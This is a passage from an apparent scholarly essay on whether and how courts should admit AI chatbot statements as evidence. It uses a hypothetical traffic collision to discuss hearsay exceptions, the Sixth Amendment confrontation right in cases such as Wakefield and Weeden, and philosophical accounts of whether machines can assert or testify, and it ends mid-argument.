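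This part of the sorting looks sensible, but the business records exception is too generous to companies that use AI routinely. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019), Edward Cheng complains that once business records are admitted, the opponent gets no equivalent of cross-examination. Horizon's branch accounts were routine business records, so they would probably have qualified, and the burden would have fallen on the subpostmasters much as it did under the English presumption.

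If no specific exception applied, a judge could turn to the residual exception, Rule 807. It admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, taking into account any corroboration, and that is more probative on the point than other evidence the party offering it could reasonably obtain. That party must also give notice. Congress meant courts to use this exception rarely, but it might become the usual way to admit AI statements.

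In the collision case, the second condition gives a better result than any other rule considered so far. The traffic signal's log and the car's camera footage are both better evidence of the light than the assistant's account of it. If the driver can get them, the judge excludes the reply and the jury sees the footage. If the camera has overwritten the footage and the log has been lost, the reply may be the best evidence left, and the judge would have to decide whether it is trustworthy. Independent tests of the assistant on similar junctions and a record of how it reached this answer would help to show that it is, but its confident tone would not.

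That inquiry into trustworthiness closely resembles the one in Rule 707, but the judge has less guidance. Supporters of Bellin's approach can reply that judges already assess the trustworthiness of human statements, and that a flexible standard will not go out of date as quickly as a definition of acceptable software. But two judges could reach opposite results on the same chatbot, and parties would have trouble predicting how a judge will rule.

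The rules also let a party offer a statement against an opponent who has adopted it as their own. Suppose the assistant had told the blue car's driver that he was doing 45 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and he forwarded the message to his insurer with the words "this is what happened." The grey car's driver could use it against him. The blue car's driver cannot adopt the reply about the red light and then offer it for himself, because the rule only lets an opponent offer an adopted statement. A judge should not infer adoption just because someone keeps chatting. People often ask a chatbot a follow-up question because they doubt its first answer.

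Following a chatbot's advice is closer to adoption, but even Krafton's chief executive may have found ChatGPT's guidance useful without believing every factual statement in it. An expert who signs a report that ChatGPT drafted has clearly adopted it and must defend it as his own testimony. A company's chatbot could raise a related issue, since the rules also treat what an employee or agent says about the job as the employer's own statement. Whether a company must answer for what its chatbot says is a question of liability law.

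Some AI statements about the crash would not be hearsay. If the assistant announced that the junction was clear just before the blue car entered, its driver could repeat the announcement to explain why he did not brake, but not to prove that the junction was clear.

Many AI statements would contain a second layer of hearsay. The assistant might have said that the light was red because it had found an account the bystander posted online. The rules require an exception for each layer, so the driver would have to justify admitting both the assistant's statement and the bystander's. This prevents him from evading the hearsay rule by having a chatbot repeat her words, a tactic that internetcases also expects courts to recognize. The safeguard works only if the assistant identifies its sources. When a language model has learned a claim from its training data, nobody may be able to tell how many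 people the claim came from or who they were.

If the reply were admitted, Rule 806 would let the grey car's driver attack the assistant's credibility as though it had testified. He could show that it had given a different answer to the same question before or after the crash. A lawyer has to hope that a human declarant contradicted herself somewhere, but he can ask the assistant the question twenty times and tally the answers, as Schopf did on a small scale with Copilot. If the maker had updated the assistant since the crash, judges would have to decide whether it was still the same declarant.

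The rule lets him present such evidence but does not entitle him to obtain it. In a 2023 essay, Roth argues that evidence law gives too little scrutiny to claims from several kinds of sources, including absent human declarants, machines and animals. On that view, treating an AI system as an absent declarant would subject its statements to rules that are already inadequate.

### Exceptions that assume a human mind

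Many hearsay exceptions rest on beliefs about human psychology. The post from Pace University argues that AI statements, even if they counted as hearsay, could not satisfy these exceptions. The exception for excited utterances, for example, assumes that a shocked person has no time to reflect or invent, but an AI system does not get startled. According to the post, the same problem applies to dying declarations and to present-sense impressions, which are descriptions of an event as it happens.

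Bellin's side can easily answer part of this, since an AI statement that does not fit one hearsay exception may still fit another. The exceptions for business records, public records, and directories or price lists that people generally rely on depend mostly on how an organization collects and checks information. They suit AI better because applying them does not require supposing that the source felt anything.

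It would be worse if an AI statement fit the words of a hearsay exception but not its purpose. Suppose the assistant is giving a running commentary and says "grey car entering on red" at the moment of the crash. This looks like a present-sense impression, which courts trust from people because the speaker has had no time to forget or make up a story. A language model can produce a false description as quickly as a true one, so its speed is no reason to believe it. The exception for statements against interest has the same problem, because it assumes that people rarely say things that could make them lose money or liberty unless they believe them. A chatbot that says "I'm sorry, that was my mistake" risks neither, and some chatbots apologize whenever a user complains.

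An amendment could deal with this by listing the exceptions that apply to AI statements and leaving out those that depend on shock, fear of death or self-interest. This would be a modest addition to Bellin's proposal, but it would make the proposal somewhat less simple, because hearsay law would no longer treat AI statements just like human ones.

### What exclusion would achieve

Roth's work gives deeper reasons to resist the proposal. *Machine Testimony* criticizes courts for forcing machine output into existing categories, including hearsay. It finds that the results are incoherent and give jurors too little help in judging a machine's credibility. Roth wrote years before Bellin proposed the amendment, but the same concerns apply to it.

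Because the assistant cannot take the stand, excluding its reply might deprive the jury of information without producing a better witness. Defenders of Bellin's view could answer that the rule also leads parties to look for other, better evidence, such as the camera footage. Experts may rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, so an accident investigator could still use the assistant's analysis in forming an opinion, and the judge could examine both the analysis and the opinion under Rule 702. The change would mostly affect the witnesses Bellin's argument is about, those who repeat an AI system's conclusion and cannot explain it.

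Roth also thinks that the move from human to machine proof has generally made trials more accurate, so a rule that excludes machine statements by default could do harm. How much harm would depend on which machines the rule covered. If it included breath testers and telephone records, parties would spend time and money fitting sound evidence into exceptions. A rule limited to systems that answer questions in ordinary language would cover Bellin's example and the assistant's reply, but it would miss a face-recognition match that an officer reads off a screen. The match may be more dangerous because it looks like a measurement.

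Treating AI statements as inadmissible hearsay would also keep out evidence that helps defendants. An innocent driver facing prosecution might have no better evidence than an AI system's record that his light was green. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not apply its hearsay rule mechanically to keep out another man's apparently reliable confessions to the crime. A defendant could make a similar argument for a statement by a well-tested AI system, but he would first need the test results, and only the company that made the system might have them.

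Roth's remaining concern is that machines mislead in ways that hearsay law was not designed to reveal. A court can exclude or admit the reply under hearsay doctrine, but neither ruling helps the grey car's driver find out whether the camera was pointed at the right signal. This is a good reason not to rely on hearsay law alone, but a weaker reason to reject Bellin's amendment, because legislators could adopt it and also give opposing parties the access and testing rights that Roth recommends.

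The two ideas could form a single rule. When the speaker is a person, a party can usually avoid a hearsay problem by bringing them to court for questioning. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Cheng and Nunn's plan to let opponents test the process behind an item of evidence includes a "process-based hearsay rule". For AI, the rule could exclude a statement unless the party offering it gave the other side the conversation, the input data and a working copy of the system. The blue car's driver would probably need a court order to get that copy from the company that made his assistant, and could get it only if the company had kept one.

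## The view that a human must answer for the machine in a criminal trial

Under the fifth view, if the state prosecuted the grey car's driver and relied on the AI assistant's reply, he could use his confrontation right to question a person close enough to the system to answer for it. Ronald Coleman makes the fullest case for this view in *Human Confrontation* (2026).

Courts have mostly rejected this view. According to *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024), they have almost universally refused to apply the confrontation right to machine output, except where it also contains a human operator's testimonial statements. They reason that a machine is not a "witness", that authentication deals with reliability, and that nobody can cross-examine a machine. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, but its rulings on laboratory evidence make some of these reasons look doubtful.

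### What Crawford changed

Until *Crawford v. Washington* in 2004, a prosecutor could use an absent witness's statement if a judge found it reliable enough. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires testimonial statements to be tested by cross-examination, however reliable a judge finds them. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a line from the majority opinion quoted by the Heritage Foundation, compared skipping cross-examination because a statement seems reliable to doing away with a jury trial "because a defendant is obviously guilty." A prosecutor now cannot use an absent person's testimonial statement as evidence that it is true unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to question them.

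Scalia's main historical example was the treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh in 1603. Lord Cobham, Raleigh's alleged accomplice, had accused him before the Privy Council and in a letter, and the prosecution read the accusations to the jury. Raleigh suspected Cobham would take them back and demanded that he appear. The judges refused, and the jury convicted.

*Crawford* creates a difficulty for the instrument view. If a statement is testimonial, the prosecutor cannot avoid cross-examination by proving that its source is reliable, and authentication mostly shows reliability. But the Court has never fully defined "testimonial". Under its usual test, which looks at a statement's primary purpose, statements made to get help in an ongoing emergency are not testimonial. Justice Clarence Thomas looks instead for formality, as in an affidavit. A court that applied the usual test to a gas chromatograph's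 output would have to consider why people built the machine, ran it or asked for the result, because the machine itself has no purposes.

### The laboratory cases

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Court held that the analysts who had signed them had to testify. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule, but the majority thought cross-examination could reveal facts about the analysts' work, such as which tests they had run, whether those tests risked error, and whether they had the skill to interpret the results. The Court did not decide what would happen if a machine issued the certificate.

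*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) came closer to that question. An analyst had used a gas chromatograph to measure the alcohol in a driver's blood and had certified the result. By the trial, the analyst was on unpaid leave, so the state called a colleague who knew the method but had taken no part in this test. One argument for allowing this substitution was that the chromatograph was the "true accuser" and the absent analyst a "mere scrivener". The Court nevertheless required testimony from the analyst who had signed the certificate. That analyst had also certified that the sample arrived intact and that the test followed the protocol. Questioning the colleague could not expose a lapse or a lie in that account, or show the jury whether misconduct was the reason for the leave. Judge Michael had made a similar point about laboratory technicians in his dissent in *United States v. Washington*.

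Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that the Court had not decided whether a state could introduce "raw data generated by a machine" along with an expert's testimony. Coleman takes this as a hint that the Court might treat a bare printout differently, but points out that even Sotomayor's example includes a human witness.

*Williams v. Illinois* (2012) produced no majority opinion. A state analyst testified that Sandy Williams's DNA matched a profile that a private laboratory had obtained from a rape victim's swabs. The analyst had no firsthand knowledge of how the laboratory had produced the profile. Four justices thought she had repeated its findings only to explain her own opinion, so the confrontation right did not apply. The other five rejected that reasoning, but one of them, Justice Thomas, provided the fifth vote against Williams because he considered the laboratory's report too informal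 to be testimonial. The decision did not require anyone from the private laboratory to testify, and it gave lower courts no guidance on machines.

The U.S. Supreme Court cleared up part of the confusion in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs that police seized from Jason Smith, but she left the laboratory before his trial. Greggory Longoni testified in her place, describing her tests from her records and then giving his "independent opinion" that the items were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. The Court held that Rast's statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution had used them for their truth. If they were also testimonial, Smith had a right to question Rast. The Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether they were, but suggested that notes kept for quality control, for accreditation or as personal reminders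 would not be testimonial.

*Smith* did not decide how to treat automated analysis, but some of its reasoning is relevant. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion holds that evidence rules do not control whether a prosecutor has used a statement for its truth, because the answer helps determine the scope of a constitutional right. By the same logic, a machine's output should not fall outside that right merely because the federal hearsay rule defines a statement as something a "person" says. On the other hand, an engineer who explains an AI system's conclusion to a jury may closely resemble Longoni, since both present the results of work they did not do.

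### DNA software on trial

In April 2010, someone strangled a man in his New York apartment with the cord of a guitar amplifier. The state laboratory found a mixture of DNA on the back of the victim's shirt collar and put the chance that an unrelated person had contributed to it at 1 in 1,088. The mixture on the cord was too complex for the laboratory to compare with the DNA of the suspect, John Wakefield. The prosecution then turned to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele uses faint signals that the laboratory's analysts disregarded. TrueAllele found the collar evidence 170 quintillion times more probable if Wakefield had contributed than if an unrelated Black person had. For the cord, the figure was 5.88 billion.

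Wakefield argued that TrueAllele's source code was the witness against him, and that its creator, Mark Perlin, was a surrogate like the colleague in *Bullcoming*. In *People v Wakefield*, New York's highest court disagreed. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) accepted that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution, which wanted the higher match statistic that the program could produce. But she held that the code was not a declarant, because no one can cross-examine it. An analyst had to set the program's parameters, and both Perlin and the laboratory analyst who had run the earlier tests testified.

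The argument about cross-examination is weak, because Raleigh's complaint at his trial was that nobody could cross-examine the absent Cobham. The ruling is easier to defend on its facts. Wakefield's lawyers questioned the person who probably knew the program best, and the defense's expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, though he thought it might have got there indirectly.

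But Perlin cannot attend every trial. At a pretrial hearing, he said the "main barrier" to adopting this kind of method was the difficulty of teaching analysts enough to testify about it. The defense got witnesses to admit that some laboratory analysts do not fully understand the mathematics. A rule that someone must answer for the software would work less well if one of those analysts testified.

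Judge Jenny Rivera agreed with DiFiore only about the result. She thought the trial judge should not have admitted the TrueAllele evidence while the code was secret from the defense and independent experts, but that the other evidence against Wakefield was overwhelming. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) notes that in her concurrence she suggested letting future defendants see the code under a protective order that would keep it from competitors.

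A New Jersey appeals court had ordered this kind of access a year earlier in *State v. Pickett* (2021), another TrueAllele case. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the source code and the records of its design, testing and bugs before a judge decides whether the program is reliable enough to use. The court ruled only on admissibility, so it did not decide whether Corey Pickett also had a right to question a human about the program. Wakefield could question a knowledgeable human but did not have the code.

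### A gunshot alert as evidence

ShotSpotter is a network of acoustic sensors that alerts police to possible gunfire. In Pittsburgh, prosecutors charged Angelo Weeden with assault and with shooting into an occupied vehicle. They introduced a printed ShotSpotter summary of when and where the shots occurred, and a detective testified about how the police department used the program, according to Justia's *Pennsylvania v. Weeden*.

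In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden* (Chief Justice Todd, 2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the confrontation right did not cover the summary of ShotSpotter data. According to Public Source, the judges regarded the summary as a repackaging of data that ShotSpotter had generated when the shots were fired, and they relied on federal rulings that allow evidence gathered in an ongoing emergency. The opinion, which the case-law site Cetient reproduces, limits the holding to "the circumstances presented".

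In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, Justice Wecht (2023) agreed with the outcome because he thought federal precedent required it. But he wrote, in a passage Coleman quotes, that admitting the ShotSpotter statements "undermines each of the foundational interests" behind the confrontation right.

The emergency reasoning applies better to the original alert than to the printed summary, which helped convict a man long after any emergency had ended. The majority could reply that a recording of an emergency call does not become testimonial when a prosecutor plays it in court. That seems right if the summary contained only what the sensors reported that night. Any later correction or interpretation, by a person or software, would be harder to treat as part of the emergency.

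In May 2026, the same court held that ShotSpotter alerts can support an arrest when combined with other factors (Hall, 2026, *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*). The confrontation right is a trial right, so police can rely on an alert when making an arrest without producing anyone to answer for it.

If courts follow *Wakefield* and *Weeden*, why an AI statement was made will matter more than the technology behind it. If the blue car had automatically warned nearby vehicles that a car was running the light, a prosecutor could compare that warning to a ShotSpotter alert. If a police officer gathering evidence had asked the assistant what happened, the answer would look more like a TrueAllele report. The reply in the collision case is hard to classify because the blue car's driver asked for it, probably with blame in mind but not a prosecution.

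That test may not last. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch both questioned the current law when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Franklin v. New York* in 2025. Alito wanted the Court to reconsider *Crawford*. Gorsuch criticized only the primary-purpose test and would ask instead whether the government is using a witness's statement in place of live testimony. If a machine could count as a witness, Gorsuch's approach would make Weeden's case much stronger, because it would no longer matter that the sensors were first used to send help.

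### Why Coleman wants a human

Coleman imagines a homicide scene where robots collect DNA. Drones carry the samples to an automated laboratory, an AI system declares a match with a suspect, and a language model writes the report. The prosecution then argues that the defendant has nobody to confront.

Coleman would treat the report as testimonial. If a human analyst had written it for the police, *Melendez-Diaz* would give the defendant the right to question that analyst, and the police should not be able to remove that right by buying a machine. Coleman does not think their motive matters, because a laboratory that automates to save money takes away the same opportunity as one that automates to avoid cross-examination. An exemption for machines would give every laboratory a further reason to automate, and over time the confrontation right could disappear from a large share of cases. Coleman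 also sees a resemblance to Raleigh's trial, because the state would again obtain an accusation in private and present it without the accuser.

Coleman thinks the right should at least cover automated statements that replace human statements it already covers. He does not claim that every device makes testimonial statements. Courts might treat a radar gun, a clock or a thermometer as part of what its operator asserts, and might find security footage too passive to accuse anyone.

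This minimum is the most persuasive part of his case, because a judge could apply it without deciding whether machines assert anything. It is less useful for software that does something no analyst did before. For example, TrueAllele drew conclusions from signals human analysts had left out, so its match statistic only partly replaced theirs.

Coleman also argues that access to source code would not be enough, because most defendants cannot read code. A human witness can explain a system in ordinary words, take an oath and perhaps have second thoughts. He would require a human even if machines became perfectly reliable, because he thinks the confrontation right protects the defendant's dignity as well as the accuracy of the verdict.

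Coleman uses "dignity" mainly to mean the inherent worth of each person, which he connects with Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves and not merely means. He adds that a person's sense of worth depends partly on recognition by others. An accuser who must face the defendant acknowledges him as a human being and has to either repeat the accusation or disavow it. The defendant also gets to take part in his own defense. Coleman compares being accused by a machine to being on trial and, like a caller to an automated booking line, asking for a representative and never reaching one. He also notes that the Constitution gives the accused a right to be "confronted" with witnesses, and that a defendant might contest a machine's output but cannot confront a machine.

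Some scholars doubt that automation threatens dignity at all. Coleman cites Tal Zarsky, who considers the connection "anachronistic". Coleman also concedes that some defendants might find it less dignified to face a human than a machine, and suggests that the law could let defendants choose between the two.

It is also unclear whether the witness would be an accuser. Raleigh demanded to face Cobham because Cobham had accused him. A software engineer who has never heard of the defendant has accused nobody, so confronting that engineer seems a poor substitute. Erin Sheley, whose work Coleman draws on, argues that confrontation protects dignity partly by making a false accuser bear the discomfort of the defendant's presence. The engineer would have no reason to feel that discomfort, having made no false accusation.

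Coleman has a partial answer. In his DNA example, an analyst could review the automated report before trial, with enough time, information and authority to reject it. An analyst who adopted the report would become responsible for it and would really be accusing the defendant. The dignity argument is convincing for such a witness, but much less convincing for someone the prosecution finds later to speak for a machine whose conclusion no human adopted.

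### Choosing the proximate witness

Coleman calls the person who testifies for a machine a "proximate witness". The prosecution would have to produce the closest sufficient human, or several if one were not enough. If nobody qualified, the judge would exclude the machine's testimonial statement. Coleman proposes four principles for deciding who qualifies and leaves courts free to add others.

*Involvement* means taking part in creating or operating the system, or in producing the evidence in this case. It can come before, during or after the machine makes its statement, but merely approving the result is not enough. New York already takes a similar view of human analysts. Accurso's *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction* describes a robbery case in which the prosecution failed to show that its DNA witness had been sufficiently involved in generating the DNA profile, the final step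 of the testing. Coleman would not always require involvement. He sees little point in making someone watch a drone carry a sample to the laboratory, and thinks an engineer who knows the drone might be a better witness.

*Knowledge* covers how the system works, how often it errs and what procedures the laboratory follows. *Representativeness* is how much of the process the witness can speak for. An analyst who watched the samples go in, monitored the analysis and reviewed the report would represent more of it than one who did only one of these, and a complicated process might need several witnesses. *Responsibility* means answering for the system or its result, as the head of the laboratory or the person who signs the report does, whether or not that person is legally liable.

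These principles could point to different people in the collision case. An engineer at the assistant's maker might understand the model but know nothing about the crash. A police analyst who had compared the reply with the camera footage would be involved but might not know how the model works. The manager responsible for the product might have neither the engineer's knowledge nor the analyst's involvement. Coleman would let courts set a usual witness for each kind of evidence, give some principles more weight, or even require one witness to satisfy all four.

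Requiring a human witness might burden prosecutors less than it seems. Many states have notice-and-demand laws, under which prosecutors announce that they will use a forensic report and the defense must object within a set time if it wants the analyst in court. Coleman would extend these laws to automated evidence. A defendant who knows that the seized powder was cocaine may have no reason to object. If a defendant did object, the laboratory could rerun the test with a suitable witness present, provided it had kept the sample. Coleman also expects companies that sell to the police to design systems that accommodate a human reviewer, because police departments want evidence they can use at trial.

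He argues that a proximate witness is better than the substitutes the Supreme Court rejected in *Bullcoming* and *Smith* because each substitute stood in for a better witness, whereas a proximate witness is the best human available. He also relies on *United States v. Owens* (1988), which guarantees an opportunity for effective but not perfect cross-examination, and compares the proximate witness to one who has lost some memory of the events. This fairly distinguishes the holdings. But part of the problem in *Bullcoming* was that the colleague who testified could not tell the jury what had happened during the test. A proximate witness who could not do so either would leave the jury no better informed, even if no better witness existed.

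### Confronting the machine instead

Roth agrees with Coleman that machine accusations should not escape the Sixth Amendment. *Machine Testimony* argues that the state can use machines to avoid responsibility for its accusations, and accepts that accusations made behind closed doors can harm the dignity of criminal procedure. But Roth thinks a machine can itself be a "witness" in the constitutional sense, and that something less than physical confrontation might be enough if the defendant has a meaningful chance to examine the state's proof and attack it in front of the jury. For a machine, that could mean seeing its earlier outputs and running it on new inputs, as Roth's proposals for testing credibility would allow.

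The two approaches would lead to different outcomes if the maker of a DNA program gave the defense full access but had no suitable employee to testify. Roth might be satisfied, while Coleman would exclude the result. The approaches could also differ if the head of a laboratory testified fluently about a program that its maker would not let anyone test. That testimony might satisfy Coleman's rule, but the defendant would lack what Roth considers essential. Access seems more important for a defendant whom the program has wrongly matched, because a face-to-face meeting, though it may matter to him a great deal, is less likely to reveal the mistake.

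The defendant could have both a human to question and access to the machine. Welton discusses options including live testimony, disclosure of source code, broader discovery, and letting the defendant tinker with the machine. Coleman himself suggests a "Human-Plus" rule requiring the prosecution to produce both a human and the machine. For a neural network, tinkering would probably be the most useful addition. The source code that the defendants wanted in *Wakefield* and *Pickett* contained the rules TrueAllele followed, but a neural network's behavior depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, which nobody can interpret just by reading.

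The law professor Sherman Clark, in *Confronting Algorithms* (2024), considers it a mistake to define what algorithms do as testimony. The subtitle's reference to "conscience catching" suggests one reason. A person's conscience may make them hesitate to accuse someone, but a program has no conscience. Calling its output testimony could make an accusation seem to have an author when nobody has taken responsibility for it.

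That is a good reason to be careful with the word "testimony", but under *Crawford*, if machine output is never testimonial, prosecutors can use it without producing anyone for cross-examination. Someone who accepts Clark's premise and still wants to protect defendants could treat the humans who rely on the output as the accusers. Coleman mentions a similar fallback, in which courts would attribute an automated statement to a relevant human. The detective in Weeden's case might then have had to defend the ShotSpotter summary as his own claim about where the shots came from, and if he could not, the jury would not have seen it.

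### Whether questioning would be more than ceremony

A proximate witness for a large neural network could answer many useful questions. In *Bullcoming*, the absent analyst could have told the jury whether the sample arrived intact and whether the test followed the protocol. An engineer could say which version of the assistant gave the reply, which footage it received, and whether any frames were missing. The defense could ask how often the assistant had misread traffic lights at night and whether the company had ignored complaints about it. Questioning could expose a careless or dishonest witness on any of these points, so it would be useful even if the engineer could not explain the model's reasoning.

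It would be much less useful for finding out why the assistant answered "red". Perlin could explain how TrueAllele reaches a conclusion because he designed its method. Nobody designs the individual patterns that a neural network learns, so an engineer who tells the jury that the model "recognized the signal" may be guessing.

Coleman thinks a defendant can benefit from making a witness admit ignorance in front of the jury. The fingerprint experiments give this some support, but they also suggest that a competent explanation of how the assistant was trained and tested could weaken the effect.

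Having a human involved can also make a process seem fairer without making it more accurate. Coleman cites a 2022 survey by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, which found that people saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, even if the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. Coleman counts this in favor of human witnesses because trust in the courts is valuable. The finding could equally be a warning, because a jury that trusts a faulty result is more likely to convict an innocent person.

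Judges could make a similar mistake. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* argues that once a witness appears, confrontation can come to mean only the opportunity to ask questions, and that opportunity can shield errors at trial from later review. *Wakefield* shows how that might happen with software. The trial judge thought that cross-examining Perlin satisfied the confrontation right, and the code stayed secret, although the appeal court also faulted the defense for not showing a specific need for it. A defendant could be worse off with a proximate witness if the judge treated that witness as a reason to refuse access to the machine.

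Courts could reduce this danger by asking what the witness had done that might have exposed an error by the machine. In the collision case, a police analyst could watch the camera footage. If the signal was visible, the analyst could testify to its color and the state would hardly need the assistant's reply. If the assistant had inferred the color from the cross traffic, the analyst could compare its answer with an accident investigator's reconstruction. Nobody can check a TrueAllele result by eye, but an analyst could run the program on mixtures of known DNA that resembled the sample in the case. The defense could then question the analyst about those checks. Someone who had only read the manual and the published error rates should not qualify as a proximate witness, and if the state had nobody better, Coleman's rule would keep the reply out.

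## Whether an AI system asserts anything

Clark objects to calling a program's output testimony, on the assumption that the program is not the author of an accusation. The drafters of the federal hearsay rule made a similar assumption when they limited assertions to what someone intends as an assertion. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could assert anything. Their answers depend mostly on what they think happens when one person believes another.

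### Believing a person and reading a gauge

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* distinguishes believing a speaker from merely believing a statement. It develops Angus Ross's idea that telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. On this account, known as the assurance view, a speaker's words are a reason to believe a statement because the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth. When the bystander tells the officer that the grey car ran the light, she gives him her word, a kind of reason that skid marks can't provide even if they are better evidence. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) defends a similar view, in which a speaker who tells a listener something takes on part of the listener's responsibility for believing it.

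Moran thinks the speaker must freely accept this responsibility. *Telling as Joint Action* (Lawlor 2019) discusses Moran's contrast between a person who blurts out a remark she meant to keep to herself and a person whose words result from an electric current applied to the brain. The first person is still answerable for her remark. A listener might learn something from the second person's words, but need not suppose that the person understood them or meant to give anyone a reason for belief. On the assurance view, a chatbot's sentences are closer to the second case unless the chatbot can take responsibility for them.

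Lawlor gives the listener a larger part, treating telling as a joint action in which the speaker proposes to give the listener a reason and the listener accepts. Lawlor points out that children take part in joint actions before they can form complicated intentions, so telling may require less planning than Moran supposes. Even the speaker who blurts something out in Lawlor's example expresses a belief and has a goal, so this weaker requirement may still exclude chatbots.

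Jennifer Lackey puts more weight on whether a speaker's words reliably track the truth than on the speaker's state of mind. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately without believing it. The pupils can gain knowledge about evolution from the teacher that she lacks herself. But Lackey reserves testimony for persons, because other sources of belief lack intentions, desires and goals.

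Billy Wheeler questions that restriction. As Freiman and Miller (2020) report in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, he argues that if a testifier need not believe what she says, it is unclear why an instrument cannot testify. The speaker also need not intend to inform the particular listener, since people can learn from conversations they overhear. This is a good reply to anyone who requires belief, but it does not fully answer Lackey, because the creationist teacher still means to teach her class, and the people in an overheard conversation still mean to tell each other something.

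Ernest Sosa goes further and treats knowledge from testimony as a kind of knowledge from instruments. In his view, both depend on a source that would not easily have indicated something false. People follow a GPS device without knowing how it works or first inferring that it is reliable, and Sosa thinks they rely on what other people tell them in much the same way. On this view, the bystander and the traffic signal's log may differ in reliability, but they give knowledge in the same way.

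Freiman and Miller object that people often say false things, so if testimony gave knowledge only by being generally reliable, it would give none. Sosa could reply that reliability belongs to particular speakers on particular subjects. Freiman and Miller's more serious objection is that an instrument stays reliable because people follow norms for building, maintaining and using it. Standard time, for example, comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks that run at slightly different rates, and people recalibrate the clocks when they drift too far apart. If people stop following such norms, an instrument's past record becomes a poor guide to its reliability.

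Sanford Goldberg separates people from instruments by the norms that apply to them. In his earlier work, how well justified someone is in relying on a thermometer depends only on that person's own grounds for trusting it, such as its record or the maker's reputation. Justification for relying on another person also depends on how well that other person formed her belief. If an officer relies on what a careless bystander tells him, his belief is less well justified, even if he did nothing wrong. American courts draw a roughly similar distinction, since they may require proof that a device works but not that an eyewitness is reliable.

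Wheeler answers Goldberg with the example of a stolen diamond. Jim steals it, and Jill buys it without asking questions. They break different norms, and Jim's guilt does not pass to Jill. Wheeler concludes that a speaker's failings need not affect whether the listener is justified, so a machine could testify even if no norms applied to it. But the example may help Goldberg more than Wheeler. Even an innocent buyer of stolen goods usually does not become their legal owner, so a defect can pass from one person to another without the guilt.

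Goldberg later accepted that the norms instrument makers follow give users legitimate expectations. But a thermometer's maker vouches only for the instrument in general, not for its reading that a child's temperature is 38.2°C, whereas a friend who says that the clinic is open vouches for that particular claim. Freiman and Miller reply with the case of a constable who sends a paperboy to find out how his wife is. The question passes through two neighbors, and the answer, "She's fine," comes back through them. These intermediaries answer only for passing the message on accurately, yet the constable has received testimony. That is true, but the chain ends with his wife, who knows how she feels, and there may be no such person behind the assistant's report that the light was red.

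### Machines that seem to speak

Tyler Burge considered the question in the 1990s when writing about computer proofs. Burge held that a person who understands an apparently meaningful message has some entitlement to believe it, unless there are reasons for doubt, and that this can extend to a computer's output. A mathematician would not always need to test the machine's reliability first. That seems reasonable for a proof program, since intelligible output is some sign that reasoning produced it. It is a much weaker sign with a language model, which can write a clear account of a crash without any data about the crash.

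Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine could assert things only in an "impoverished" sense, because he thought assertion involved deciding whether to say what one believes. When a machine prints something that does not match its internal state, he wrote, it has broken down rather than lied, because it has not tried to make anyone believe something that it disbelieves.

Philip Nickel replied that a machine can produce insincere speech if its function is to report the truth and its designer deliberately programs it to do otherwise. An engineer who worked on call-center systems gave Freiman and Miller a real example. A recording that tells a caller "your call is third in line" may give a number that the designers chose to keep people from hanging up. Volkswagen's emissions software did something similar. In both cases, though, the designers are the ones trying to mislead someone. Nickel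 himself assigned ultimate responsibility for artificial speech to people, to companies or to nobody.

Wheeler also considers a speaker's capacity for insincerity important, because it gives people a reason to trust the speaker rather than merely rely on it. Wheeler discusses experiments in which people playing games with robots treated the deceptive ones like human players. These experiments are evidence of how people respond to deception, but people could respond the same way to a machine that only followed a program.

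The insincerity test excludes an automated gate announcement at an airport. Freiman and Miller think this is a mistake, because the same announcement would be an assertion if an employee made it, and passengers would learn from it in the same way. They propose calling a machine's linguistic output "quasi-testimony" if designers built the machine so that listeners would experience its output much like human testimony, and if the output conforms to a norm of accuracy like the one for human testimony in that setting. A date stamp on a photograph qualifies, but an ultrasound image does not because it is not linguistic.

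This explains why passengers do not need a manual to understand a gate announcement, but the category would be a poor guide for a court. A DNA program that prints only a likelihood ratio needs more scrutiny than a gate announcement, even though it sounds less like a witness. The accuracy requirement is also awkward, because a person who says something false without checking has still testified. Read strictly, Freiman and Miller's definition could exclude a reply that a chatbot made up, which is the case where a listener most needs protection.

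Freiman and Miller wrote before modern chatbots and listed four differences between machines and people. Machines could not make playful remarks or move outside scripted contexts, they lacked moral worth, and they made different kinds of mistakes. For example, a computer once charged a man $81 billion for a tank of gas, which no human cashier would have done. They expected to reconsider the category if machines changed, and chatbots now joke and move easily between subjects. The remaining differences do not show that a machine cannot make a claim. A speaker who makes strange mistakes is still a speaker, and whether something has moral worth seems to be a separate question.

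Freiman later argued (2023) that beliefs people get from conversational AI are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based, and called them "technology-based beliefs". *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) describes "AI-testimony" as output that states a proposition, is produced and delivered without another human's direct involvement, and is experienced by people as similar to human speech. Unlike quasi-testimony, AI-testimony has no separate accuracy requirement, so the category includes invented answers and does not help a listener decide which answers to believe.

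### The argument from answerability

The main argument against AI assertion is about responsibility. It draws on Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, and can be set out in three premises:

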